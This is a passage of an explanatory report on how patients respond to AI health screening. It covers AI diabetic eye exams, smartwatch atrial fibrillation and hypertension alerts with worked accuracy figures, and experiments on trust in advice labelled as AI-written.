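| United States, adults | 36% | 12% | Comparison group came from an earlier period |
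| Rwanda, RAIDERS | 52% | 40% | Comparison group heard days later, by text and phone |
| China | 78% | 58% | AI group got a report with treatment advice |
| Thailand | 89% | 71% or 77% (the review gives both) | AI group got text reminders |

In every one of these studies, patients could have behaved differently without trusting AI any more than before. The exam takes place during a visit they are already making. A positive result gives them a specific reason to see an eye doctor, which a routine referral does not. They hear the result while a nurse is there to explain it and perhaps book the appointment, and a reminder helps them remember to go. The gains were largest where attendance had been lowest, which fits the idea that practical obstacles had kept patients away. Leigh and colleagues add that a human grader at the clinic, or an eye doctor on a live video link, could also give immediate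 results. To measure the effect of trust, researchers would have to give AI and human results at the same speed and in the same way.

Faster results do not remove every obstacle to follow-up. Nine of the 25 young people whom the software flagged in ACCESS did not see an eye doctor within six months, and nearly half of the Rwandan patients who received an immediate result did not attend follow-up. A prompt result is of little use to patients who cannot afford the journey or whose eye clinic cannot treat them.

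### Accepting the test while trusting eye doctors more

In ACCESS, 85% of the AI group said they were likely to choose an AI exam next time, and 57% said they were likely to choose an eye doctor. Many said yes to both, so these answers do not show that they had rejected eye doctors. Of the 15 survey respondents in the other group who had seen an eye doctor, 93% said they were likely to choose AI, although the trial had not given them an AI exam. They may simply have liked the idea of avoiding another appointment.

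In a Danish survey, Krogh, Nielsen and colleagues found both acceptance of AI eye screening and doubts about it. Between March 2022 and December 2023, 298 patients with type 2 diabetes had an AI eye check at their general practice. Staff told them that only the AI would analyse the images. Patients heard the result within minutes and then filled in a questionnaire.

| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
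|---|---|---|---|
| Would accept future screening at the general practice | 58% | 27% | 9% |
| Would accept future screening by an ophthalmologist | 20% | 38% | 36% |
| Ophthalmologists detect more through experience | 44% | 35% | 11% |
| AI should only double-check | 40% | 29% | 24% |
| Would prefer an ophthalmologist even if AI were better | 33% | 30% | 31% |
| Worried about AI analysing the images alone | 27% | 33% | 32% |

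The low figure for ophthalmologists is odd, because 80% of the patients had been screened before and Danish ophthalmologists do most of that screening. Respondents probably read the first two statements as a choice between two places and chose the more convenient one. Patients who distrusted AI were only very slightly less willing to have the test again. Krogh and colleagues suggest that convenience may matter more than trust in AI.

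A third of patients said they would choose an ophthalmologist even if AI were better. Accuracy studies will not change their minds, because they were already assuming the AI was more accurate when they answered. They may value a conversation with a doctor, or want someone to be responsible for the result.

Patients in this study risked little by accepting the test, because in ten of the 12 practices they were all due to see an ophthalmologist afterwards, whatever the AI's result. The researchers also excluded anyone whose eye exam could not be completed, for instance because of small pupils. Such exams caused a lot of trouble in Thailand, so the study did not hear from the patients most likely to have had a bad experience.

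Rwandan patients were more enthusiastic about the AI itself. *Using AI to screen for diabetic retinopathy in Rwanda* (2023), published by AOP, a British optometrists' association, reports that 64% of the 827 people screened preferred AI to human grading. Orbis, the eye-care charity that provides the software, reports overall satisfaction of over 99%. Yet only about half of the people who received an immediate positive result at these clinics attended the referral visit, so satisfaction with the test is a poor guide to who will act on the result.

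*Trust in AI-Supported Screening in General Practice Among Urban and Rural Citizens* (Wewetzer, Goetz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the general public in the northern German state of Schleswig-Holstein, using diabetic eye screening as its main example. Of the 5,000 adults sent questionnaires in late 2023, 1,790 replied. On a six-point scale where 1 is the most trust, physicians' diagnoses averaged 1.96 and AI's averaged 3.53, almost exactly the midpoint. (The paper reverses the scale's labels in one place, but its discussion of the results makes sense only if low numbers mean more trust.) The paper concludes that trust in general practitioners' diagnoses was about six times greater than trust in AI's, but these averages do not support that ratio.

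City residents trusted AI diagnoses slightly more than rural residents did, at 3.38 against 3.63. This runs against the usual argument for the technology, that it will help people who live far from a specialist. A person's general attitude to AI in medicine was the strongest predictor of trust, and alone accounted for about half of the variation. Many respondents were probably expressing a view of AI in general rather than of a particular eye test.

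The German respondents rated reliability as the most important feature of an AI eye test, ahead of trust in the practitioner. They cared much less about the length of the exam or the need for eye drops. In ACCESS and RAIDERS, however, a quicker or easier route clearly changed what patients did. These findings are compatible because people can sincerely rank reliability first and still miss an appointment because it means another day off work. Most of the German respondents were not facing that choice when they answered.

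### Staff who cannot check the image

Most of the people who give patients an AI eye result can't look at the image and disagree with the software, as a radiologist can with a mammogram. For *Valuable insights into general practice staff's experiences and perspectives*, Krogh, Hentze and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 staff, nearly all nurses, from 12 Danish practices. The practices' software marks a result green for no visible changes, yellow for a few, red for several and grey for a poor image.

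Most of the staff felt confident about passing on results, but some were comfortable only with green ones. One nurse said she did not doubt the software and worried only that a red result would make the patient anxious. Most staff told patients with a yellow or red result that the test was preliminary and not definitive. In ACCESS, by contrast, Wolf and colleagues write that patients with a positive result were "immediately informed of the diagnosis." So whether a patient thinks she has a diagnosis may depend on how the clinic words the result.

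The nurses' ease with green results is understandable, but in an autonomous service no one would check a wrong one, as with a wrong all-clear from DERM. About 82% of Danish patients with type 2 diabetes have no retinopathy, so a nurse who sees a long run of green results learns little about how many cases the software misses. Several staff knew that an ophthalmologist would see the patient anyway. One who said she trusted the software added that "it's definitely reassuring to know that they'll still go to the ophthalmologist." Three staff members had not fully considered whether the results were valid.

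Most of the Thai nurses felt able to tell whether a retina looked abnormal, but not how severe the disease was. They hoped to learn from the AI, and some wanted it to support them in disagreements with doctors. "They don't believe us," one nurse told Beede and colleagues. Like the Danish psychologists with their mental health model, the nurses valued the software for confirming what they already thought, but they also expected it to make senior colleagues take them seriously. That could help patients when a doctor has wrongly dismissed a nurse's judgment. If the nurse and the software are both wrong, though, their agreement will make the error harder to challenge.

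### Doubts about the companies in India

In India, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people involved in AI eye screening: five eye doctors, four officials from government health programmes, three developers, two lawyers and a bioethics expert. All thought AI had an important role in screening. One eye doctor said it could deal with up to 80% of diabetic eye problems in the community without needless referrals, which would leave specialists free for severe cases.

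Some interviewees still did not want to delegate the work. One official would not trust anyone "of a lower caliber than an eye surgeon, be it AI." That is a demanding standard in a country with too few eye surgeons to examine everyone with diabetes, since many patients would not be examined at all without AI. It is easier to defend for patients the software flags, who need a surgeon's opinion anyway.

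The interviewees' other main concern was how companies get the images they use to develop their software. One developer said his company had run its own screening camps and examined more than 94,000 people, which helped improve its model. Another said the company wanted whatever data it could get and excluded nothing. Developers found it easier to collect data through private clinics than through public hospitals, which have stricter checks and slower approval. One of the lawyers said patients see little point in asking about privacy when what they want is good health, and warned that it is easy to re-identify people from supposedly anonymous data.

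Chauhan and colleagues call for clearer consent and for rules about who is accountable when the software is wrong. Better accuracy would not meet either demand. A patient at a screening camp could get a correct result and still have good reason to object if nobody had told her that the company would keep her photographs to train its product. The researchers interviewed no patients, so their study does not show how many would mind, or how many would refuse a free eye test on those terms if the nearest specialist were a day's journey away.

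## Smartwatch alerts for irregular heartbeat and high blood pressure

A smartwatch checks its wearer in the background for weeks or months. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, the watch shows an alert, and no clinician is involved unless the wearer contacts one. If it finds nothing, the wearer gets no message. Patients at an eye clinic, by contrast, know they are having a test, and a nurse is usually there when the result arrives.

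The Apple Watch has separate alerts for possible atrial fibrillation and possible hypertension. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that often comes and goes and is a leading cause of stroke. Hypertension is chronic high blood pressure, which can lead to heart attacks, strokes and kidney failure. Many people have one of these conditions without knowing it.

### From the pulse to the alert

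Both alerts start from the same signal, the change in blood volume with each heartbeat. Green lights on the back of the watch shine into the wrist, and sensors detect this change.

The rhythm alert software examines the timing of heartbeats. The watch takes a short recording about every two hours if the wearer is still, and more often if the beats are irregular, according to *Leveraging Apple Watch for Cardiovascular Care*, an Apple-funded guide for clinicians by O'Quinn, Desai and colleagues. Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues (2025) report in *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* that in the version researchers tested in 2019, five irregular recordings out of six triggered an alert. They calculate that a continuous episode would have to last at least 75 minutes to trigger one.

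Newer watches can also record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, if the wearer opens an app and holds a finger on the watch for 30 seconds. A cardiologist can read that trace and disagree with the software's label.

The hypertension alert is less direct, because the watch cannot measure blood pressure. Apple (2025) describes software that takes one-minute pulse recordings about every two hours over 30 days, while the wearer is awake and sitting still. One algorithm, trained on pulse recordings without any blood pressure data, picks out features of the signal. Other models, trained with readings from home blood pressure cuffs, turn those features into risk scores. If the average score passes a threshold, the software sends an alert, which does not include a blood pressure reading. *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026), written for American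 family physicians, explains that the alert encourages wearers to measure their blood pressure at home for seven days and then consult a doctor.

### The Apple Heart Study

The largest early test of the rhythm alert was the Apple Heart Study, which Apple funded. Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation*, report that 419,297 people joined over eight months and used the alert for a median of 117 days. Only 2,161 (0.52%) received an alert. The researchers offered these people an online consultation and posted them an ECG patch to wear for up to a week. They got back 450 patches with usable data, 34% of which showed atrial fibrillation.

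The other 66% of alerts were not necessarily false, because people put the patch on an average of 13 days after the alert, and an intermittent rhythm may not come back during the week they wear it. When the watch sent another alert while someone was wearing the patch, the patch confirmed atrial fibrillation 84% of the time. But these people had already had one alert, so they were much more likely to have the disorder than the average wearer. Neither figure gives the chance that a first alert is right.

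Of the 1,376 people who returned a survey 90 days after their alert, 57% had contacted a health care provider outside the study. The share was 76% when the study's own online doctors were included, according to Stanford Medicine (2019). If none of the people who didn't return the survey had contacted anyone, that 76% would fall to about 48% of everyone who received an alert.

### Who sees a doctor after an alert

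More recent evidence from Japan suggests that many people don't see a doctor after an alert. In *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts*, Kakei, Senoo and colleagues (2026) followed 3,820 people aged 60 or over who were being treated for high blood pressure. Participants used a home blood pressure monitor that also records an ECG, not a watch. Over three months, 1,700 of them received at least one alert for possible atrial fibrillation, with advice to consult a doctor. Only 399 of those alerted (23.5%) did so within that time.

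Staying at home was often reasonable, because cardiologists who later examined the recordings behind the alerts confirmed atrial fibrillation in only 220 of the 1,700 people (13%). The instructions called for four recordings a day, about 360 over the three months, so false alarms could accumulate, as they would with frequent memory tests.

However, the people who stayed at home could not know whether their own alert was false. The researchers withheld the cardiologists' findings from participants to observe what people did unprompted. Kakei and colleagues estimate that 105 of the 220 people with confirmed atrial fibrillation still had no diagnosis after a year. The estimate is rough because it subtracts all the diagnoses that alerted participants reported, some of which may have belonged to people outside the 220, and because a fifth of the 220 did not answer the final survey.

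People who got alerts on two consecutive days had about twice the odds of seeing a doctor, which is a sensible response to a repeated alert. People also seem to have judged the alert partly by how they felt, and those who had no palpitations on the day had about half the odds of seeing a doctor. However, a lack of symptoms is a poor reason to dismiss an alert. In a Dutch trial of watch screening, 12 of the 21 people in the watch group whom doctors diagnosed with atrial fibrillation had noticed no symptoms.

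That trial, described in the American College of Cardiology's *EQUAL* (2026), randomised 437 people aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke to either wear an Apple Watch for six months or receive usual care. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 9.6% of the watch group and 2.3% of the usual-care group. According to TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients*, participants recorded an ECG when the watch alerted them or when they had symptoms. Two cardiac nurses reviewed every recording within 24 hours, so participants did not have to decide alone whether an alert needed a doctor's attention. The nurses discussed suspicious recordings with a cardiologist and phoned the patient if the cardiologist confirmed a problem.

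The review also caught false alarms. Of 37 people with at least one ECG initially labelled as atrial fibrillation, 17 did not have it. All the patients with a diagnosis started blood thinners, which can cause bleeding, so acting on the label alone would have exposed people without the condition to that risk for no benefit. EQUAL is good evidence for a watch backed by a clinical team, which most people who buy a watch don't have.

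### Anxiety and extra care

Alerts can also make patients anxious and prompt them to contact a doctor. *Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being* (Rosman et al., 2024) compared 83 people who used a wearable device with 89 who did not, all already diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. A fifth of the users felt anxious and always contacted their doctor when they got an irregular rhythm alert. Users also had more ECGs, heart scans and ablations (a procedure to treat the irregular rhythm) than non-users. Most users still said the device helped them feel safe (Healio, 2024).

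The study cannot show that the devices caused the extra care. The researchers matched users with similar non-users, but people who worry about their heart may be more likely to buy a watch. Some of the extra care may also have been useful. A fifth of 83 is only about 17 people, and all of them knew they had a heart condition, so the figure may not apply to healthy wearers. Apple does not intend its rhythm alert for people who already have the diagnosis.

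*False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches*, a trial in stroke survivors, found that people who received false alerts felt physically worse and less confident about managing their symptoms. The sample was modest and the follow-up short, but the finding is plausible because stroke survivors have good reason to fear another stroke. In EQUAL, the watch group made no more emergency visits than the other group (5.9% against 8.3%, a difference that could be due to chance). A nurse's answer within a day may have kept some worried people out of hospital, though the trial did not test this.

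### Apple's blood pressure alert: a worked example

The FDA cleared Apple's hypertension alert in September 2025. In Apple's validation study, 1,863 people with no previous diagnosis wore the watch and measured their blood pressure at home twice a day for 30 days. The alert had a sensitivity of 41.2% and a specificity of 92.3%. If 1,000 people used it and 200 of them had undiagnosed hypertension, at those rates about 82 of the 200 would get an alert, and so would about 62 of the 800 without hypertension.

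| | Have hypertension | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 82 | 62 | 144 |
| No alert | 118 | 738 | 856 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

An alert raises a wearer's chance of having hypertension from 20% to about 57% (82 of 144 alerts are correct), which is a good reason to check with a blood pressure cuff. Getting no alert lowers the chance only to about 14% (118 of 856 people without an alert have hypertension).

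Apple deliberately set the alert's threshold to limit false alarms. Of the 99 people in the study who got an alert without having hypertension, 53 still had above-normal blood pressure and might benefit from advice. The missed cases are harder to justify, because the alert found only 54% of people in the study's more severe category, who most needed treatment.

Sensible Medicine's *How Good is the Apple Watch at Detecting Hypertension?* questions whether a study of about 2,000 people justifies releasing the feature to millions, and whether participants measured their blood pressure as instructed. The sample seems large enough, since the uncertainty range for sensitivity is only 37% to 45%. A bigger limitation is that the study covered a single 30-day period. The software reassesses users every 30 days, so over a year it may find more cases and also raise more false alarms, but Apple gives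 no figures for this.

Researchers at the universities of Utah and Pennsylvania applied Apple's accuracy figures to American survey data. University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability* (2026) gives how likely people in several groups are to have undiagnosed hypertension.

| Group | Before using the watch | After an alert | With no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
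| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |

Across all eligible American adults, about 69% of alerts would be correct and about 21% of people with no alert would have hypertension, according to figures in MedTech Dive. That implies that about 29% of eligible adults have hypertension, so the worked example assumes a low rate by American standards. The figures for each group are approximate because the researchers used the same accuracy for everyone. Apple found that the alert misses more cases in people under 60 and raises more false alarms in older people.

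### Why no alert is not an all-clear

People aged 60 or over who have had no alert are still more than twice as likely to have hypertension as people under 30 who have never worn the watch. The older group has more reason to want a cuff measurement, but may feel less need for one because the watch has not alerted them.

The rhythm alert can also miss cases, but for different reasons. The watch takes no recordings while the wearer is moving about, and it can miss episodes that fall between recordings. O'Quinn and colleagues cite a validation study in which the alert had a sensitivity of 88% compared with a continuous ECG patch. But Johnson and colleagues say its sensitivity is unknown for the patients who matter most, those whose stroke risk is high enough to justify treatment. None of the large studies put patches on everyone, so none could count the cases among people who got no alert. In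 a similar study of Fitbit devices, everyone whose patch showed atrial fibrillation had already had an alert, yet only 68% got another while the patch was detecting it. As with ungradable eye photographs, some accuracy studies left out people with poor recordings, according to *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*.

Unlike diabetic patients whose eye test is negative, a smartwatch wearer who gets no alert receives neither a result nor a date for the next test. The wearer cannot tell a normal month from one in which the watch was too loose to record properly.

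The Utah and Pennsylvania researchers and Lin fear that people who get no alert will feel reassured and skip proper screening, but little research has measured whether this happens. Apple tells users during set-up that not everyone with hypertension will get an alert, but they may not remember this years later. The nearest evidence comes from *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*, an interview study of patients who recorded their own ECGs on a watch. They felt safe when the software reported a normal reading and anxious when it reported an abnormal one. They did not think it essential for a clinician to monitor the recordings, but said it would reassure them when a reading was abnormal. These patients were responding to a message that their recording was normal, so the study does not show how people interpret months without any message. Researchers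 could investigate this by comparing how often wearers who get no alerts and similar people without watches have their blood pressure checked.

Whether the hypertension alert does more good than harm could depend on how many people skip a cuff check because they got no alert. In the worked example, 82 people with hypertension get an alert. If they respond as people have to rhythm alerts, between a quarter and 57% of them, or roughly 19 to 47 people, will see a doctor. Another 118 people have hypertension but get no alert. If a third of them skip a cuff check they would otherwise have had, 39 diagnoses will be delayed. On those assumptions, the gain could be small or even negative. If almost nobody skips a check, the alert is clearly worthwhile.

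### What doctors do with an alert

Cardiologists treat a rhythm alert as a reason to test, not as a diagnosis. O'Quinn and colleagues advise a standard 12-lead ECG if the patient may still be in the abnormal rhythm. If the rhythm comes and goes, they advise a continuous monitor, such as a 48-hour Holter monitor or a patch. They advise against using the watch to monitor patients when a decision such as prescribing blood thinners depends on the result. For a hypertension alert, Adam Bress, the senior author of the American analysis, recommends a careful cuff measurement in the clinic, then considering readings at home or from a portable monitor. Many people's blood pressure is different at the doctor's office, so readings from a single visit may be misleading.

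This testing takes time and equipment. Johnson and colleagues estimate that about 560 million people own a suitable smartwatch. If 0.8% of them got a rhythm alert and each wore a patch for a week, health services would have 31 million days of ECG to analyse. They assume that everyone with an alert completes the test, but only about a fifth did in the Apple and Fitbit studies. At that rate the total would be nearer 7 million days, though it would grow the longer people wore their watches. Johnson and colleagues also say the testing would confirm 3.5 million cases, but their own figures imply about 1.5 million, since about 4.5 million people would get an alert and a third of those tested would have the disorder.

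Johnson and colleagues mainly object that monitors would go to people with smartwatch alerts instead of stroke patients. Stroke patients should have at least 72 hours of monitoring, but many get less because of cost and poor access. A week of patch monitoring finds atrial fibrillation in about a third of people with an alert, compared with 15% to 24% of stroke patients. But people who buy smartwatches tend to be young, and many of those with confirmed atrial fibrillation have such a low risk of stroke that blood thinners would not help them. Finding a case in a stroke patient is more useful, so Johnson and colleagues have a good argument for putting stroke patients first when monitors are scarce.

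One response is to give the watches to people who stand to benefit, as the EQUAL trial did. The trial found one extra case for every 14 people it screened, but it was too small to show whether finding these cases prevented strokes, and TCTMD notes that earlier screening trials had mixed results. O'Quinn and colleagues suggest that doctors agree with each patient beforehand which recordings the patient should send, to whom, and how long a reply will take.

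Johnson and colleagues propose letting AI read the follow-up ECGs of high-risk patients, with a human stepping in only when the AI finds something important. In a study that Johnson also led, the risk of a missed finding was 14 times lower with AI than with ECG technicians. The AI raised more false alarms, which would affect about 8% of patients over a week of monitoring, compared with 3% with technicians. That looks like a good trade-off, since a doctor can catch a false alarm on review, while a missed case would never reach one. Under this proposal, though, a patient could get an alert from one AI and an all-clear from another without a clinician ever looking at the trace.

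Hypertension alerts may send more patients to general practitioners than rhythm alerts send to cardiologists. In the worked example, 144 of every 1,000 wearers get a hypertension alert, compared with about five in every 1,000 who got a rhythm alert in the Apple Heart Study. High blood pressure is much simpler to confirm, though, and patients can do most of the testing themselves. A week of home cuff readings gives the doctor measurements to work from, but the doctor has to start from the beginning with patients who bring only the alert, including those who cannot afford a cuff.

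## Experiments that change who the advice is said to come from

The eye screening trials could not isolate the effect of trust in AI, because the AI and human results also differed in speed and convenience. Label experiments remove such differences. Every participant reads the same medical advice, but the researchers randomly vary who they say wrote it. If people who think an AI wrote the advice trust it less, the label must be the reason. In a variant, people consider equally accurate services that differ in who provides them.

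Patients who cannot judge medical advice for themselves have good reason to consider who gave it, partly because a doctor can lose their licence for giving bad advice. It is therefore a little harsh to call a lower rating for AI a bias, as researchers often do because the advice is identical.

### The worry that a machine overlooks the individual

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) ran the best-known early experiments, published in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*. In one, they offered people a free stress diagnosis. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* reports that 40% signed up when told a clinician would make the diagnosis, compared with 26% when told a computer would, although both groups saw the same accuracy information. This is one of the few experiments of this kind in which people made a real choice.

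Longoni and colleagues explain the result by "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will treat a patient as an average case and miss what is particular to her. Two findings support this explanation: describing the automated care as tailored to the patient's characteristics reduced the resistance, and adding a doctor's input eliminated it, according to a summary from NYU's Stern School of Business.

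The worry is partly justified in screening. DERM classifies a photograph of a mole, whereas a dermatologist reviewing the case also reads the patient's history. But a human grading hundreds of retinal photographs from distant clinics may have no more information about each patient than the software has. People may be comparing the AI with a family doctor who knows them, when the alternative is a stranger looking at the same image.

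### Accuracy figures and explanations

The stress experiment held accuracy equal, so it cannot show whether people would accept a more accurate machine. Longoni and colleagues varied accuracy in three other experiments. Participants compared two providers of skin cancer screening, emergency triage or pacemaker surgery on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference. When a human and a computer were equally accurate, people tended to prefer the human. When the computer was slightly better at skin cancer screening, the average rating was 4.6 in the computer's favour, and when it was much better, the average was 6.0.

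Longoni and colleagues described this as resistance to AI even when it performs better, because people favoured a superior human more strongly than a superior computer. Critics replied that participants had still preferred the more accurate computer to the less accurate human. Longoni and Bonezzi (2020) then clarified, in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, that people weigh this resistance against other considerations, such as cost and performance. If so, a large enough advantage in accuracy can outweigh the resistance for most people. It would not persuade everyone, since a third of the Danish eye patients said they would choose an ophthalmologist even if AI were better.

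Patients rarely get such a clear comparison. The participants read one accuracy figure for each provider and had no reason to doubt it. A patient at a skin clinic would have to compare separate sensitivity and specificity figures for the AI, often from the manufacturer, with figures for dermatologists who examined other patients.

Explanations may help for a different reason. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found that people resist medical AI partly because they find algorithms hard to understand, and partly because they overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions. Few patients could say how a radiologist recognises a tumour, but they do not notice that they lack this knowledge. Explaining the software could therefore make it seem less strange, though it would not help patients spot a wrong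 result.

### The same advice under three labels

Chatbots that write fluent medical advice made these experiments easier to run. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,280 people read the same four exchanges between a patient and an online adviser, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. One group read that a doctor had written the answers, another that an AI had, and a third that a doctor had worked with an AI. ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a doctor had edited them, so only the third label was true.

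People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic under both labels that mentioned AI. Both labels also made people less willing to follow the advice in the second experiment, which was the only one to measure this. The labels did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

The effects were small. In the first experiment, average reliability ratings were 0.28 standard deviations higher under the "doctor" label than under the "AI" label. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person who saw the "doctor" label would give the higher rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. When Reis and colleagues offered people a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice, 19.3% saved it under the "doctor" label and 18.5% under the "AI" label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who trusted the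 AI's advice less were apparently still curious to try the tool.

### How large the penalty is now

Most newer experiments, including some with patients, find that people rate advice less favourably when told it comes from AI, but they also show that other factors can matter as much. In July 2025, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg randomly assigned 1,502 American adults to be told that advice came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT, as reported in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*. Participants found the human nurse's advice the most credible. Calling the AI a nurse and describing its medical training gave it no advantage over ChatGPT.

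Two research teams varied the real author as well as the label. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 142 people answers to health questions, some written by health professionals and some by GPT-4, with labels that were sometimes false. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 1,455 members of an advisory panel at Duke University's health system in North Carolina, nearly all of them current or former patients. Both teams found that people preferred what the AI had written but gave lower ratings when it was labelled as AI-written.

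The label can also affect how people view a doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for family doctors, some of which mentioned that the doctor used AI.

| Experiment | What people rated | No AI label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landrum and colleagues | Credibility of advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 ("AI nurse"), 3.21 (ChatGPT) |
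| Sun and colleagues | Trust in health information (1 to 5) | 4.04 | 3.82 |
| Cavalier and colleagues | Satisfied with the message | 82% | 78% |
| Reis and colleagues | Doctor's trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.62 (uses AI for diagnosis) |

In every row, people still rated the AI version above the midpoint, so they trusted it somewhat less but did not reject it. Among the Duke patients, the quality of the writing mattered more than the label. The AI's messages scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction on a five-point scale, while disclosing an AI author lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with naming a human one. The AI's messages were longer and more detailed, which may explain their appeal. One of the three topics was a scan that might show cancer, the closest any of these experiments came to a screening result. The drop from disclosing an AI author was not detectably larger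 for that message than for one about a prescription refill request.

Sun and colleagues also looked for signs of trust beyond what people reported. They recorded the eye movements, heart activity, sweating and skin temperature of 40 people reading health information in a laboratory. Some of these signals differed with the label, and a model trained on them could tell high reported trust from low with 73% accuracy. This suggests that people read the text differently when they think an AI wrote it. But the signals reflect attention and arousal, which could come from interest or suspicion as well as trust, and they do not show whether anyone would follow the advice.

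In Landrum and colleagues' experiment, people who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as slightly more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18) and did not hold for ChatGPT. An AI screening test might therefore appeal to some people who avoid doctors.

### Why a doctor who uses AI can lose trust

The lower ratings for advice attributed to a doctor working with AI are puzzling, because surveys consistently find that people want a clinician involved. In *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, 71% of 518 patients wanted AI as a second reader and only 4% were comfortable with AI alone.

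Surveys and label experiments give different results partly because participants make different comparisons. A survey usually shows the options side by side, so "doctor plus AI" looks like an extra check. The review *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* cites one study in which 83% of patients chose AI-assisted screening over either a doctor or an AI alone. In a label experiment, each person sees only one arrangement, so someone who reads that a doctor used AI can't compare it with an AI-only option and may wonder why the doctor needed help.

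The doctor's role also matters. In the 2024 experiments, the combined label described a chatbot whose answers a doctor had "revised and supplemented". A patient who asks for AI as a second reader presumably imagines the AI checking the doctor's work instead.

Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked people in Germany to imagine four eye consultations, including a check for diabetic eye disease. In the first experiment, 489 people trusted a doctor whose AI only highlighted features of the image as much as one who used no AI, but they trusted a doctor less when the AI suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment, with 570 people, also varied whether the doctor judged the images before seeing the AI's output. The table gives average trust on a seven-point scale, calculated from the researchers' statistical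 model.

| | AI highlights features | AI suggests a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor sees images and AI output together | 5.51 | 4.87 |
| Doctor judges the images first | 5.54 | 5.36 |

Participants penalised a suggested diagnosis heavily only when the doctor saw it from the start. Many worried that a tired or hurried doctor would simply repeat what the AI said, which is known as automation bias. They preferred the doctor to see the suggestion later, the order that protected radiologists' independent judgement in the Stockholm breast screening study. The pattern was similar across all four consultations, but the participants' average age was about 25, so older patients may see it differently.

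These results reconcile the surveys with the experiments. People want a clinician who can overrule the AI, and they lose some trust when they suspect that the clinician is only approving its output. A programme that promises "clinician review" without saying what the clinician does may be trusted less than the surveys suggest. But the order of reading is unlikely to explain everything, because in the 2025 advertisements even using AI for administration lowered people's willingness to book an appointment, from 3.61 to 3.32 out of 5.

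### When the doctor and the AI disagree

Patients who see both a doctor's and an AI's opinion may have to choose between them. In *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, a survey of hospital patients, 67% said the doctor's diagnosis should prevail when the two disagree, and only 3% said the AI's should. People respond differently when they are asked about a specific case.

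In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 American adults to imagine that a lung cancer screening scan had found a small nodule. One opinion put the chance of cancer at 1% to 2% and recommended another scan in six months. The other put it at 5% to 15% and recommended more imaging immediately.

| What participants read | Chose what the radiologist recommended |
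|---|---|
| Radiologist alone: wait | 63.0% |
| Radiologist and AI: wait | 63.3% |
| Radiologist: test now; AI: wait | 64.5% |
| Radiologist: wait; AI: test now | 47.9% |

The AI's finding made no difference when it was as concerning as the radiologist's or less so. When it was more concerning, just over half of the participants chose the immediate test against the radiologist's advice, and they also rated the radiologist lower. Their choice is understandable, because a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary scan and they could not tell which finding was right. But if patients see AI flags that radiologists consider false alarms, many may still want the extra test.

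When an AI disagrees with a doctor in a conversation, it can also lower people's opinion of the doctor. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 135 American adults discussed their own sources of stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended a form of talking therapy, and an AI assistant then agreed or disagreed. Agreement made the recommendation more credible, while disagreement made people see more medical uncertainty and think the doctor was lazier. Both effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex human-like.

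The participants talked about their real problems, which makes the experiment more lifelike than a written scenario. But whether therapy suits someone is a matter of judgement, whereas a biopsy or a better scan can often settle a disagreement over a screening result. People may also be right to see more uncertainty when two competent sources disagree. The researchers suggest that doctors explain why the AI might differ, for instance because its training data included few people like the patient.

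A field experiment suggests that real patients may complain about a doctor's advice and still follow it. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some patients at a Chinese hospital access to a chatbot before their appointments. The study covered over 10,000 visits. The chatbot usually warned about medicines, especially antibiotics and traditional Chinese remedies, but recommended tests almost without reservation. Patients with access reported less satisfaction and less intention to follow the doctor's advice, yet they kept appointments, bought medicines and completed tests about as often as other patients.

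Access to the chatbot did change the doctors' decisions. It cut the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it, so the effect on those who did was probably much larger. The changes occurred mainly among doctors who said they were open to patients' input. The study gave patients extra advice rather than changing only who the advice was said to come from, but it is still a reason for caution about studies that measure only whether people say they would follow advice.

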